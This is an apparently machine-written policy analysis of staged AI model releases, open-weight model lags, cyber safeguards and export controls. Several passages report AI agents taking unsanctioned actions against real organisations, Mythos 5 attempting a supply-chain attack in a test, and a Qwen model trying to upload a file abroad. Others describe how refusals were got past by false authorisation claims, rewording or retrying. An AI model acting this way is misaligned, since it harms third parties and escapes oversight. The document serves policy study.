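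Vetting users does not control what the model does. AISI is about as trustworthy a user as a developer could find, yet during one of its routine hacking tests, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October AISI published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). AISI has since tightened the security of its tests, but smaller organisations with vetted access may not be able to do the same.

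A small group of users is easier to monitor but leaves out many defenders. Project Glasswing had members in more than 15 countries by June, so most countries had none. Foreign members also waited longer than the first American ones to regain access to Mythos 5. On 30 June, although the export controls were gone, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore foreign members' access.

Applying for access is harder for small firms and independent researchers. Large companies have staff to handle applications and can vouch for their employees, while a freelance bug hunter may have neither kind of help. OpenAI lets individuals apply, but it began Astra's release with a limited set of organisations and is adding others in phases. Freelancers find many of the flaws that companies pay rewards for, so leaving them out makes the head start less useful.

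### The defenders' head start

A staged release protects people only if defenders find the software's flaws, its makers write fixes, and the organisations that run it install them, all before attackers get the same capability. AI has greatly sped up finding flaws, but Project Glasswing showed that writing fixes can take months, and installing them is often slow too.

Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, which predates the present wave of AI-discovered flaws, examined flaws on a US government list of those that attackers were known to exploit. Organisations took about 55 days to repair half of them after a patch became available, while signs of mass exploitation appeared after a median of five days. Such a delay harmed hospitals in England in 2017, when the WannaCry malware disrupted about a third of the country's health service trusts 59 days after Microsoft published a patch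 for the flaw it used.

The head starts of 2026 look short by comparison. GPT-5.6's early users had 12 days before the government cleared the model for everyone. Nine weeks passed between Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable 5. At Verizon's pace, that would have been long enough to install about half of the patches if they had all existed on the first day, but most did not.

Astra's release left even less time for repairs. Irregular reported that its tests of the model before launch had uncovered an unknown flaw in several versions of a widely used open-source database, including the newest, and produced a working exploit. Irregular withheld the technical details of its findings because some of the flaws might still have been present in systems in use. OpenAI opened the model to paying customers within days of the limited launch, so the public had to rely on Astra's safeguards rather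 than on repairs.

Publishing a patch also creates a danger, because attackers can sometimes study it to work out how to exploit the flaw it fixes, as Anthropic acknowledges. A programme that produces thousands of patches therefore gives attackers many such clues, and organisations that install the patches late are in more danger than before the flaws became known. That is still better than leaving every system vulnerable indefinitely, but much of the benefit goes to organisations that can install patches quickly.

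Installing security repairs in a hurry can itself make systems fail. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, technology failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported that organisations were racing to repair flaws AI had found. The director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the National Security Agency's outage. Officials did not blame patching for the other failures, and the government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them.

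With more time, organisations could test fixes before installing them. But a developer can only delay its own model, and OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Giving organisations more time would require an agreement among the leading developers or a government able to make all of them delay their models.

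## Do open-weight models make restrictions pointless?

A restriction can keep a capability from attackers only until an open-weight model has it too, but so far open-weight models have taken longer to catch up than most restrictions have delayed a release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to vetted partners in April 2026, and about seven months passed before anyone could download a model with comparable hacking skills. By comparison, the US government's review of a new model lasts at most 30 days.

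The argument that restrictions are pointless has four steps:

1. Open-weight models match the best closed models after a lag.
2. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards.
3. Nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them.
4. Restricting closed models therefore burdens lawful users and barely slows attackers.

Uren (2026) made this case in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, two weeks after the US government had Fable 5 withdrawn. Uren called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to prepare for a world where everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. That means putting less effort into export bans and compulsory safeguards, and more into securing computer systems.

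The third step is true, though a downloaded model becomes less dangerous as defenders fix the flaws it can find. The other steps need more qualification.

### How long the lag is

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures general ability with an index that combines many benchmarks. It defines an open-weight model's lag as the time between the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well and the day the open-weight model's weights were published. When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

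The lag in hacking is longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated four to seven months in July, shorter than the lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI gave a range because it used two kinds of test. On 70 short exercises, GLM-5.2 did as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI trusts the exercises more because it had few simulated networks.

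By December, an open-weight model had made the same large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring, which AISI had warned in July might not happen. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with better security. Kimi's weights came out 148 days (about five months) after Anthropic released Mythos 5. Neither model could take over AISI's hardest network, but both of OpenAI's Astra models have. If open-weight models stay five to seven months behind, one will match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability between February and April 2027.

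### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference comes from which skill is tested. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online tracker, put GLM-5.2 about 3.4 months behind on general ability, while AISI found the same model four to seven months behind on hacking. In July, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on turning known flaws into working attacks. It scored 32.2%, against 76.2% for the leading US models, according to The Decoder. The most severe kind of attack lets the attacker run any code on the target, and the US models achieved it in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it in none.

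The estimated lag also depends on the choice of benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers may tune their models to public benchmarks, or the questions may leak into the training data. Either would make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Timing also has a large effect. Epoch AI published its hacking estimate a week before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, so a newer estimate might well show a shorter lag.

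Raschka's 64 days also measures only how far behind K3.1 Pro was on the day its weights came out, when it matched Fable 5.1, a model from September. A government would want to know how long a particular level of ability stays out of attackers' hands. For the hacking level of Mythos 5, which K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach, that was 148 days. Open-weight models are released at intervals, so most capabilities stay exclusive for longer than the lag on release day suggests.

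All these lags are measured from a closed model's release. Developers finish and test their models before then, and they have stronger ones they haven't released, so open-weight models are further behind what exists inside the laboratories. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. His method counts only models the public can use, so it would exclude Mythos Preview, for example. Measured from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April, the wait for K3.1 Pro was 211 days, or about seven months. That figure is more useful for judging defenders' head start, which begins when vetted defenders get the model.

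### Does distillation shorten the lag?

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Answers that show the working are especially useful, because the new model can learn the method as well as the conclusion. A developer who does this still has to build a capable model, but avoids much of the expert labour and trial and error that went into the original.

If the lag is short largely because of distillation, restrictions on closed models could lengthen it by keeping copiers out. Anthropic says three Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If that is right, they clearly thought the answers were worth having, but it doesn't show how much the answers helped.

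This autumn provided a rough test of whether Chinese models depend on distillation. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, and that Chinese developers released only fast, cheap models and no flagships from late July until October. Many people took the lack of flagships as proof that the developers had depended on copying. Kimi K3.1 Pro then cut the gap between the best open-weight and closed models on one index from 12 points to three. 佘 calls this the most direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese models owe everything to distillation, and reports that Moonshot credited the earlier Kimi K3 to its own architecture.

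K3.1 Pro shows that Chinese developers can progress without fresh answers from American models. It doesn't rule out that such answers speed them up, since Moonshot could have used material collected before the defences were in place. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, largely reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. A developer can do this with or without also training on a rival's answers (distillation). Distillation probably shortens the lag, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much.

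Distillation may also help explain why the lag is longer in hacking, as The Decoder suggested in its report on Kimi K3. Distillation can copy only the answers a model gives, and the public versions of the best American models refuse most requests to write an attack. If this is right, classifiers slow the spread of hacking skills to open-weight models as well as stopping individual users.

### How easily the safeguards come off

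Once people run a model on their own computers, the main safeguard left is refusal training, which AISI calls "often easily reversible" by anyone with the weights. AISI seldom needed to reverse it in its tests. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused a hacking exercise, AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

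Uren accepts that safeguards on open-weight models are weak but thinks people overrate those on closed models. He describes a man in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Security researchers who received a copy of the man's working files judged that he had little skill. He told the models that his targets had authorised the work, and in more than 1,000 sessions they objected ten times. Each time, he reworded the request and carried on.

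The case shows that a request alone isn't enough to distinguish an attacker from a hired tester. But both models came out in late 2025, before Anthropic and OpenAI added much stricter cyber safeguards in 2026. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block even authorised penetration testing, so the man's cover story shouldn't work on them. The case is therefore a better argument for checking who users are than for giving up on safeguards.

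### How much time withholding can buy

Suppose a developer gives a new capability to vetted defenders today and keeps it from the public for R months, while an open-weight model matches it after L months. Attackers get the capability from whichever release comes first, so withholding it protects people for at most the shorter of R and L months.

| Restriction | Withheld for (R) | Open-weight lag (L) | Protection, at most |
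|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day government review | 1 month | 5 to 7 months | 1 month |
| Mythos Preview, until the release of Fable 5 | 2 months | 7 months | 2 months |
| Mythos-level hacking, blocked for Fable users | No end date | 7 months | 7 months |

Open-weight models make no difference to the first two restrictions. The review would lose its purpose only if the lag fell below a month, and the Glasswing partners' two-month head start ended because Anthropic chose to release Fable 5. Open-weight models do weaken the third restriction. Anthropic still blocks hacking requests to Fable, but since 4 November an attacker has been able to get similar help from K3.1 Pro, assuming it matches Mythos Preview as well as it matches Mythos 5.

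It is therefore pointless for a developer or government to try to withhold a capability permanently once an open-weight model has it. Reviews and staged releases can still be useful because they end long before open-weight models catch up.

The calculation leaves out several things:

- **Closed rivals.** If a rival sells the same capability with weak safeguards, protection ends then.
- **Leaks.** Outsiders got into Mythos Preview while it was restricted, and a thief who stole the weights would end the protection at once.
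- **Effects of R on L.** Nobody outside can distil a model that only vetted users can reach, so withholding it may lengthen the lag. It may also send customers and money to open-weight developers, which would shorten it.
- **What defenders do.** The months protect nobody unless somebody uses them to repair software.

It also considers only a single capability in isolation. Anyone with enough hardware can now get Mythos-level hacking, but not Astra-level hacking. As long as open models lag behind closed ones, a lasting policy of giving defenders each new closed model first would keep them some months ahead of attackers.

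The claim about lawful users also has a weakness. If an open-weight model can replace Fable for an attacker, it can also replace it for a security tester whom Fable refuses, so a better substitute makes the restriction less of a burden. Some burden remains, because many companies can't or won't use Chinese models, and the best closed models are still better at most work. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "a state of perpetual catch-up", because closed models keep getting good at new and more valuable tasks.

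### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a model is the risk it adds to that from existing tools, such as search engines, hacking software and other models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An assessor names a specific threat and estimates how serious it is without the model and how good the existing defences are. The assessor then looks for evidence of how much risk the model adds and considers how easily people could defend against the added risk. Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time did not establish how much risk open models added.

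A study published in January 2024 by RAND, a US research institute, tested whether language models help people plan a biological attack. Teams role-played the attackers, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. Experts found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' plans, but the study used 2023 models, so the result is weak evidence about today's.

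Developers can also test the worst case before they publish weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. The retrained model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and was at most slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. OpenAI released the original gpt-oss. This method is cheaper than an experiment with people, and it accounts for attackers' ability to retrain the model. But it doesn't measure whether a person could carry out an attack with the model's help.

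A model's marginal risk depends heavily on what it is compared with. Moonshot justified releasing K3.1 Pro partly by saying that it was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). That comparison understates the marginal risk, because the public can use those closed models only with their safeguards on. A fairer comparison is with what an attacker could already download. On Moonshot's own test, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% and K3.1 Pro scored 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). By that measure, K3.1 Pro added little, at least on this kind of task.

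But if each developer compares its model only with the latest open one, every release can look harmless while the total danger keeps rising. DeepSeek's release makes Moonshot's look acceptable, and Moonshot's will do the same for the next model's. An assessor can avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2024.

Marginal risk also matters when deciding whether to restrict closed models. In June, Anthropic showed that the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could reproduce what Amazon's researchers had got from Fable 5, in effect arguing that the bypass added no risk. But those tests covered only simple flaws. People who argue that restrictions are futile also go too far when they assume that a model nearly as good on average is equally useful for every attack.

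### Are a few months enough for repairs?

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. Seven months was plenty for Mozilla, which repaired hundreds of flaws in Firefox. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and they needed far longer, having fixed few of the flaws reported to them. Once a fix is released, organisations need weeks more to install it. The lag helps a company most if it writes its own fixes and can send them to users automatically.

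Even those companies are at risk between writing a fix and delivering it. Firefox is open source, so its developers publish a fix in the code before users receive the update. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Each attack would have needed only one click from the victim. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking, but it could do this because the fixes had already revealed where the flaws were.

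Programmes such as Glasswing therefore have to speed up the delivery of fixes as well as the discovery of flaws, or attackers will use weaker open models to exploit the flaws that the best closed models find. Mozilla could shorten the time between publishing a fix and shipping it to users. That is harder for a hospital whose equipment needs testing before every update.

Withholding a model's dangerous skills for a few months helps defenders much less in biology than in hacking. A software company can fix a flaw in days and send the fix to millions of machines, but a vaccine takes months or years to develop, test and distribute, and nobody can prepare one for every possible virus. Defenders could need years to prepare for a model's dangerous biological skills, and open-weight models would catch up long before then. Keeping such skills out of open-weight models is therefore more important in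 biology than in hacking.

### Who can run a large model?

The best open-weight models are free to download, but running them takes expensive hardware. Kimi K3, which was trained further to make K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Stored compactly at half a byte each, these parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. A top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model would take about 44 cards. Uren's picture of a Mythos-level model on every desk is therefore not yet true.

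But attackers don't need to own the hardware. Cloud companies rent out servers with eight large AI chips, which have enough memory for the whole model, and other companies offer open-weight models through an API. AISI estimated that a full attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those prices won't stop a criminal who hopes to extort thousands of dollars from a victim.

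Renting brings back some control. A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse and ban customers, as Anthropic does, and a cloud company can ask who is renting its chips. These checks work best against people with little skill or money, because other attackers can look for a less careful company in another country. The need for hardware also makes it more expensive to attack thousands of targets at once.

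This obstacle shrinks with time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. If that also holds for hacking, which Epoch AI did not test separately, a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview could run on a home computer by about April 2027. A restriction would then have protected against well-equipped attackers for seven months and against people with only a home computer for up to a year.

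### Leaving hacking out of the training data

Moonshot is the first major open-weight developer to publish detailed figures on trying to make a flagship model worse at hacking. The model's ability to exploit flaws had kept rising during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to attack. Maier explains that Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both from the public version's training but kept the general coding tasks.

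It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the older Kimi K3, so the cuts undid about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

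AISI's December result suggests that filtering had an even smaller effect, since the released version of K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on the simulated networks despite the filtering. Its hacking ability was therefore not kept below the level that Anthropic thought too dangerous to sell without safeguards.

Filtering seems to work better for biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch without text related to biological weapons, then tried to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and they were no worse at unrelated tasks. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

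Two things probably explain why Moonshot got so much less from its cuts. First, Moonshot made them after K3 had finished pre-training, so the model may already have learned a lot about security, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. Second, knowledge about weapons consists largely of specialised facts, which a developer can leave out, while hacking draws on the same understanding of code that makes a model a good programmer. If a developer removed everything useful for hacking, few programmers would want the model.

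Moonshot's reduction also may not last. An attacker could train the released model on security material to try to recover the missing 9.5 points. The biology experiments suggest that this is difficult when a model has never seen the material, but K3.1 Pro probably has seen it. An attacker also has little reason to do this as long as DeepSeek offers a model that scores higher on the same test. Filtering would protect the public only if all the leading open-weight developers did it, and even then it would probably give only a little protection against hacking.

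### Are open weights a reason to restrict more?

Someone could accept the first three steps of the futility argument and draw the opposite conclusion, that governments should act earlier and on more than the release of closed models. If, in about half a year, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as today's best closed one, without safeguards and with no way to recall it, then a government that waits for evidence of harm will act too late.

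A government could try to lengthen the lag between closed and open-weight models by making closed models harder to copy, with stricter identity checks and fewer accounts that can send huge numbers of questions. This would inconvenience every customer, and it is unclear how much copying helps the developers who do it. Stronger defences against distillation did not prevent K3.1 Pro. Such checks make more sense for dangerous subjects, where refusals may already have slowed the copying, than for ordinary use.

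A government could also slow the development of closed models. This would delay open-weight models too, to the extent that their developers follow the leaders. But Moonshot's experience suggests that hacking skill comes with general training in coding, so open-weight developers would probably reach the same level on their own, only later. Closed models also give defenders early warning, because AISI can test them and report what anyone will be able to download some months later. If the closed companies slowed down and the open-weight ones did not, the first model with a new dangerous ability might be open-weight, and nobody could withdraw it after release.

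The most direct response is to restrict the open-weight models themselves. The case for this is stronger in biology, where weaknesses can't be fixed fast enough, than in hacking. In hacking, defenders have some time before open models catch up with closed ones, and open models also help people check old software for flaws. But most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so a US or EU law could not by itself stop them from releasing their models.

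## Can governments restrict open-weight models themselves?

A government can stop developers on its own territory from publishing a model's weights, if its courts allow it. It has much less power over developers abroad, and almost none over copies that people have already downloaded. The United States, the European Union and China have all written rules for advanced models, and each is more lenient toward open releases than closed ones in at least part of its rules.

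Besides the developer, a state could restrict the sites that host the weights, the cloud companies that run the models, the businesses that build on them, or the supply of chips for training.

### Stopping the developer before publication

Governments can keep an open-weight model from everyone only by restricting it before the developer publishes its weights. US officials considered this in 2024 and decided against it. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report by the Commerce Department's NTIA, compared three policies: restricting weights, monitoring the risks, and accepting or promoting openness. Restrictions might make it harder to design biological weapons and might slow rival countries. But they could also hamper safety research and drive investment abroad, and the risks would remain if other countries didn't adopt similar rules.

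NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with set thresholds and act when the risks became large enough. It admitted that the government lacked the capacity to do this for many of the risks.

The advice was reasonable for the models of 2024, but monitoring works badly for open weights, which nobody can recall after publication. Officials would need to test open models before publication, and the White House framework of August 2026 doesn't include such testing.

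The Biden administration's January 2025 export controls covered some closed weights but not open ones. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule from the Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS (2025), took effect on 13 January. It required licences to export the weights of certain advanced closed models, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). The aim was to keep rivals from getting weights that developers wanted to keep secret. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model weaker than the best open one, because controlling such a model would protect little that wasn't already public.

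Companies had until 15 May to comply, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, as WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) reported.

The EU exempts open-source developers from part of its AI Act. If they publish a model's weights and architecture under a free and open-source licence, they don't have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must give regulators and business customers. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so the developers of the strongest open models must assess risks and report incidents, just as OpenAI must.

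The European Commission's guidelines also deny the exemption to licences that require large commercial users to get separate permission. Some new Chinese licences include this requirement, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The Commission could fine a developer that uses such a licence or ask it to withdraw the model, but people who had downloaded the weights would keep them.

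Some bills in Congress would let US officials stop an open release, but a developer in Beijing could ignore an American order unless it had business in the United States to lose. The Commerce Department has already put Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell it. The listing doesn't restrict publishing weights, so Z.ai has continued to do so.

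### China's rules for its own developers

Beijing could restrict open models far more effectively than Washington because it has most of the leading open-weight developers under its control. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Two people familiar with the talks said the discussions covered both closed and more open models. At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts had proposed barring the most sensitive frontier models from public release or restricting them to domestic use.

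The draft rules that followed on 16 October were much milder. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), from China's Ministry of Commerce, proposed adding 23 AI technologies to a catalogue of banned and restricted exports, and required exporters to register certain transfers immediately. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reported that models with more than 2 trillion parameters would be restricted. But Xie and Huang's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) reported that technology already public would be exempt, and that new open-source releases would get automatic licences, in most cases as soon as the developer applied.

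The draft also bans the export of technology for generating and mutating malware with AI. If officials applied the ban to general-purpose models that are good at hacking, they could block many open releases. But a ministry spokesperson described the controls as narrow and said most AI technology could still be exported freely.

The Chinese draft defines an export differently from the US directive against Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Lutnick treated a foreigner's use of a model over the internet as an export. The Chinese draft excludes access through APIs, websites and apps, but covers installing a restricted model on servers abroad. Its definition fits the technology better, since an API customer never receives the weights.

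So far, registration doesn't seem to have stopped any release. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, although the model's 2.8 trillion parameters exceed the proposed threshold.

Alibaba, by contrast, kept the weights of its new flagship Qwen4-Max closed when it launched on 16 November (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). At 2.4 trillion parameters, Qwen4-Max is also above the threshold, but the draft rules don't explain Alibaba's choice well, because Moonshot had published a larger model twelve days earlier. Alibaba sells access to Qwen4-Max and may not want competitors to host it.

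The decision looks more like a return to Alibaba's earlier practice than a Chinese move away from open weights. Qwen3.8-Max, released in August, was the first of the company's Max models with public weights, and Alibaba plans to publish smaller Qwen4 models, according to the Korean forum post *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Still, registration gives Beijing advance notice of releases. Once the catalogue is final, officials could start refusing licences they had promised to grant automatically.

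### Hosting sites and cloud companies

Hugging Face is based in New York, so Congress could require it to remove Chinese open-weight models from its site. In 2024 Congress barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025. The Court relied on the risk that China would collect Americans' data through the app. That reasoning applies less well to open-weight models, because a model running on a user's own computer doesn't routinely send data to its developer.

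A foreign developer would have other ways to publish. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, and Chinese developers also use ModelScope, a site run by Alibaba. People can share weights directly, too. After Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023, Meta got GitHub to remove a tool for downloading it, but copies kept circulating on file-sharing networks.

US rules for cloud companies have so far dealt mainly with training. The 2025 rule included a presumption that certain cloud services would lead to an unauthorised export of a controlled model, according to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*. The government could also ban American cloud companies from running particular open models. The companies could recognise an exact copy by comparing files, but would struggle to recognise a version that a customer had renamed and retrained. Other customers could rent servers in a country without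 the ban.

### Businesses that build on Chinese models

Republican chairmen John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino published the results of a seven-month investigation on 20 November 2026. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), their committees examined how American companies had built Chinese open-weight models into their products, and whether US policy left them a good alternative. The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

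The chairmen compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese firm. The chairmen expect models to be harder to trace than the equipment, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

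The chairmen are right about tracing, but their comparison with network equipment is weaker on replacement. They say themselves that replacing a model can take months, whereas removing the equipment takes years. A company that holds the weights can also keep using them if relations with China break down.

The worry that a model might act against its user is harder to dismiss. Stan reports that in October the AI company Cohere said an open Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. Cohere sells competing models, and one incident doesn't show that anyone designed the model to do this. The incident is still a reason for a company to limit the internet access of an agent it doesn't fully understand.

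The chairmen's twelve recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and having companies list the AI models inside their products. They also want the government to test Chinese models systematically and support American open-weight models. Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Australia and Taiwan took a narrower step in early 2025, when they barred DeepSeek from government devices.

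Bans on official and industrial use protect the organisations that would otherwise run the models, but they don't keep the weights from the public or from criminals. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. Restricting what American contractors may install would not have prevented these attacks.

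### Chips for training

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Those controls stayed in force when the Trump administration dropped the 2025 rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls have helped keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, although Chinese companies are finding workarounds.

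Chip controls can slow a foreign developer that would ignore an order not to publish. But officials who block a chip sale can't know whether the buyer would have trained a dangerous model or released its weights. The controls therefore delay an AI medical assistant as much as a hacking tool, and they do nothing about models that already exist.

### How the US lost control of encryption

In the 1990s the US government tried to stop another kind of software, strong encryption, from spreading. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Officials wanted to keep reading foreign communications, so the government classified strong encryption software as a munition and required exporters to get a licence from the State Department.

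In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. He released it for free, partly in response to a Senate bill that called for government access to private messages. PGP soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators looked into whether he had broken export law for about three years, then closed the case in January 1996 without charges. Meanwhile, MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book, which people could legally send abroad. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program.

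The controls had more effect on ordinary products. Netscape's web browser had 128-bit keys in its American version but effectively 40-bit keys in its export version. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez used spare computing power to break a message protected by the export version in eight days.

The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the controls in court in 1995. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. An appeals court panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, reasoning that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other. The full court withdrew that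 decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the case left no binding appeals ruling. In 2000, however, another appeals court also held that encryption source code is protected speech.

The government relaxed the controls in stages:

- **1996:** President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys.
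- **1998:** The government dropped that condition for 56-bit products. A few months earlier, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had broken a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.
- **2000:** Companies could export retail products of any strength to most countries after a one-time review. People could publish encryption source code online if they told the government where to find it.

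Court cases were only part of the reason. American companies were also losing sales to foreign competitors, and online shopping needed strong encryption. A 1999 survey led by George Washington University researchers counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

The controls also left a lasting weakness. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weakened keys from the export era, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

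### How far the comparison holds

Encryption software and model weights are both easy to copy, and a ban in one country does not stop foreign suppliers. Restrictions on either fall most heavily on law-abiding customers. A criminal in 1995 could use PGP while an ordinary foreign shopper had a browser with weak keys. Similarly, an attacker can use Kimi K3.1 Pro while Fable 5 refuses requests from a legitimate security tester.

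The free speech argument for open-source software applies only partly to model weights. NTIA noted that some people think the First Amendment protects publishing weights, as some courts had found it does for open-source software. But nobody can read trillions of weights and learn from them the way programmers do with source code. Printed at one character per parameter and 5,000 characters per page, Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill 560 million pages. A court might therefore see weights as more like a machine than a book.

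Clinton made a similar argument in 1996, when he ordered controls on encryption software because of what it could do, regardless of any information it might also convey. The order also denied encryption software the usual export exemption for publicly available software. A president could try the same with model weights, though publishers would probably sue.

Frontier models are easier to control at the source than encryption software was, because they cost so much to train. One programmer could write PGP at home, but only a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, can afford to train a leading model. If both governments agreed to stop certain open releases, they could cover nearly all the strongest models, which no two governments could have done for encryption. In September they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they have announced no such limits.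 They would have to agree before a model is published, because retraining an open model to remove its safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars, the House Homeland Security Committee estimates.

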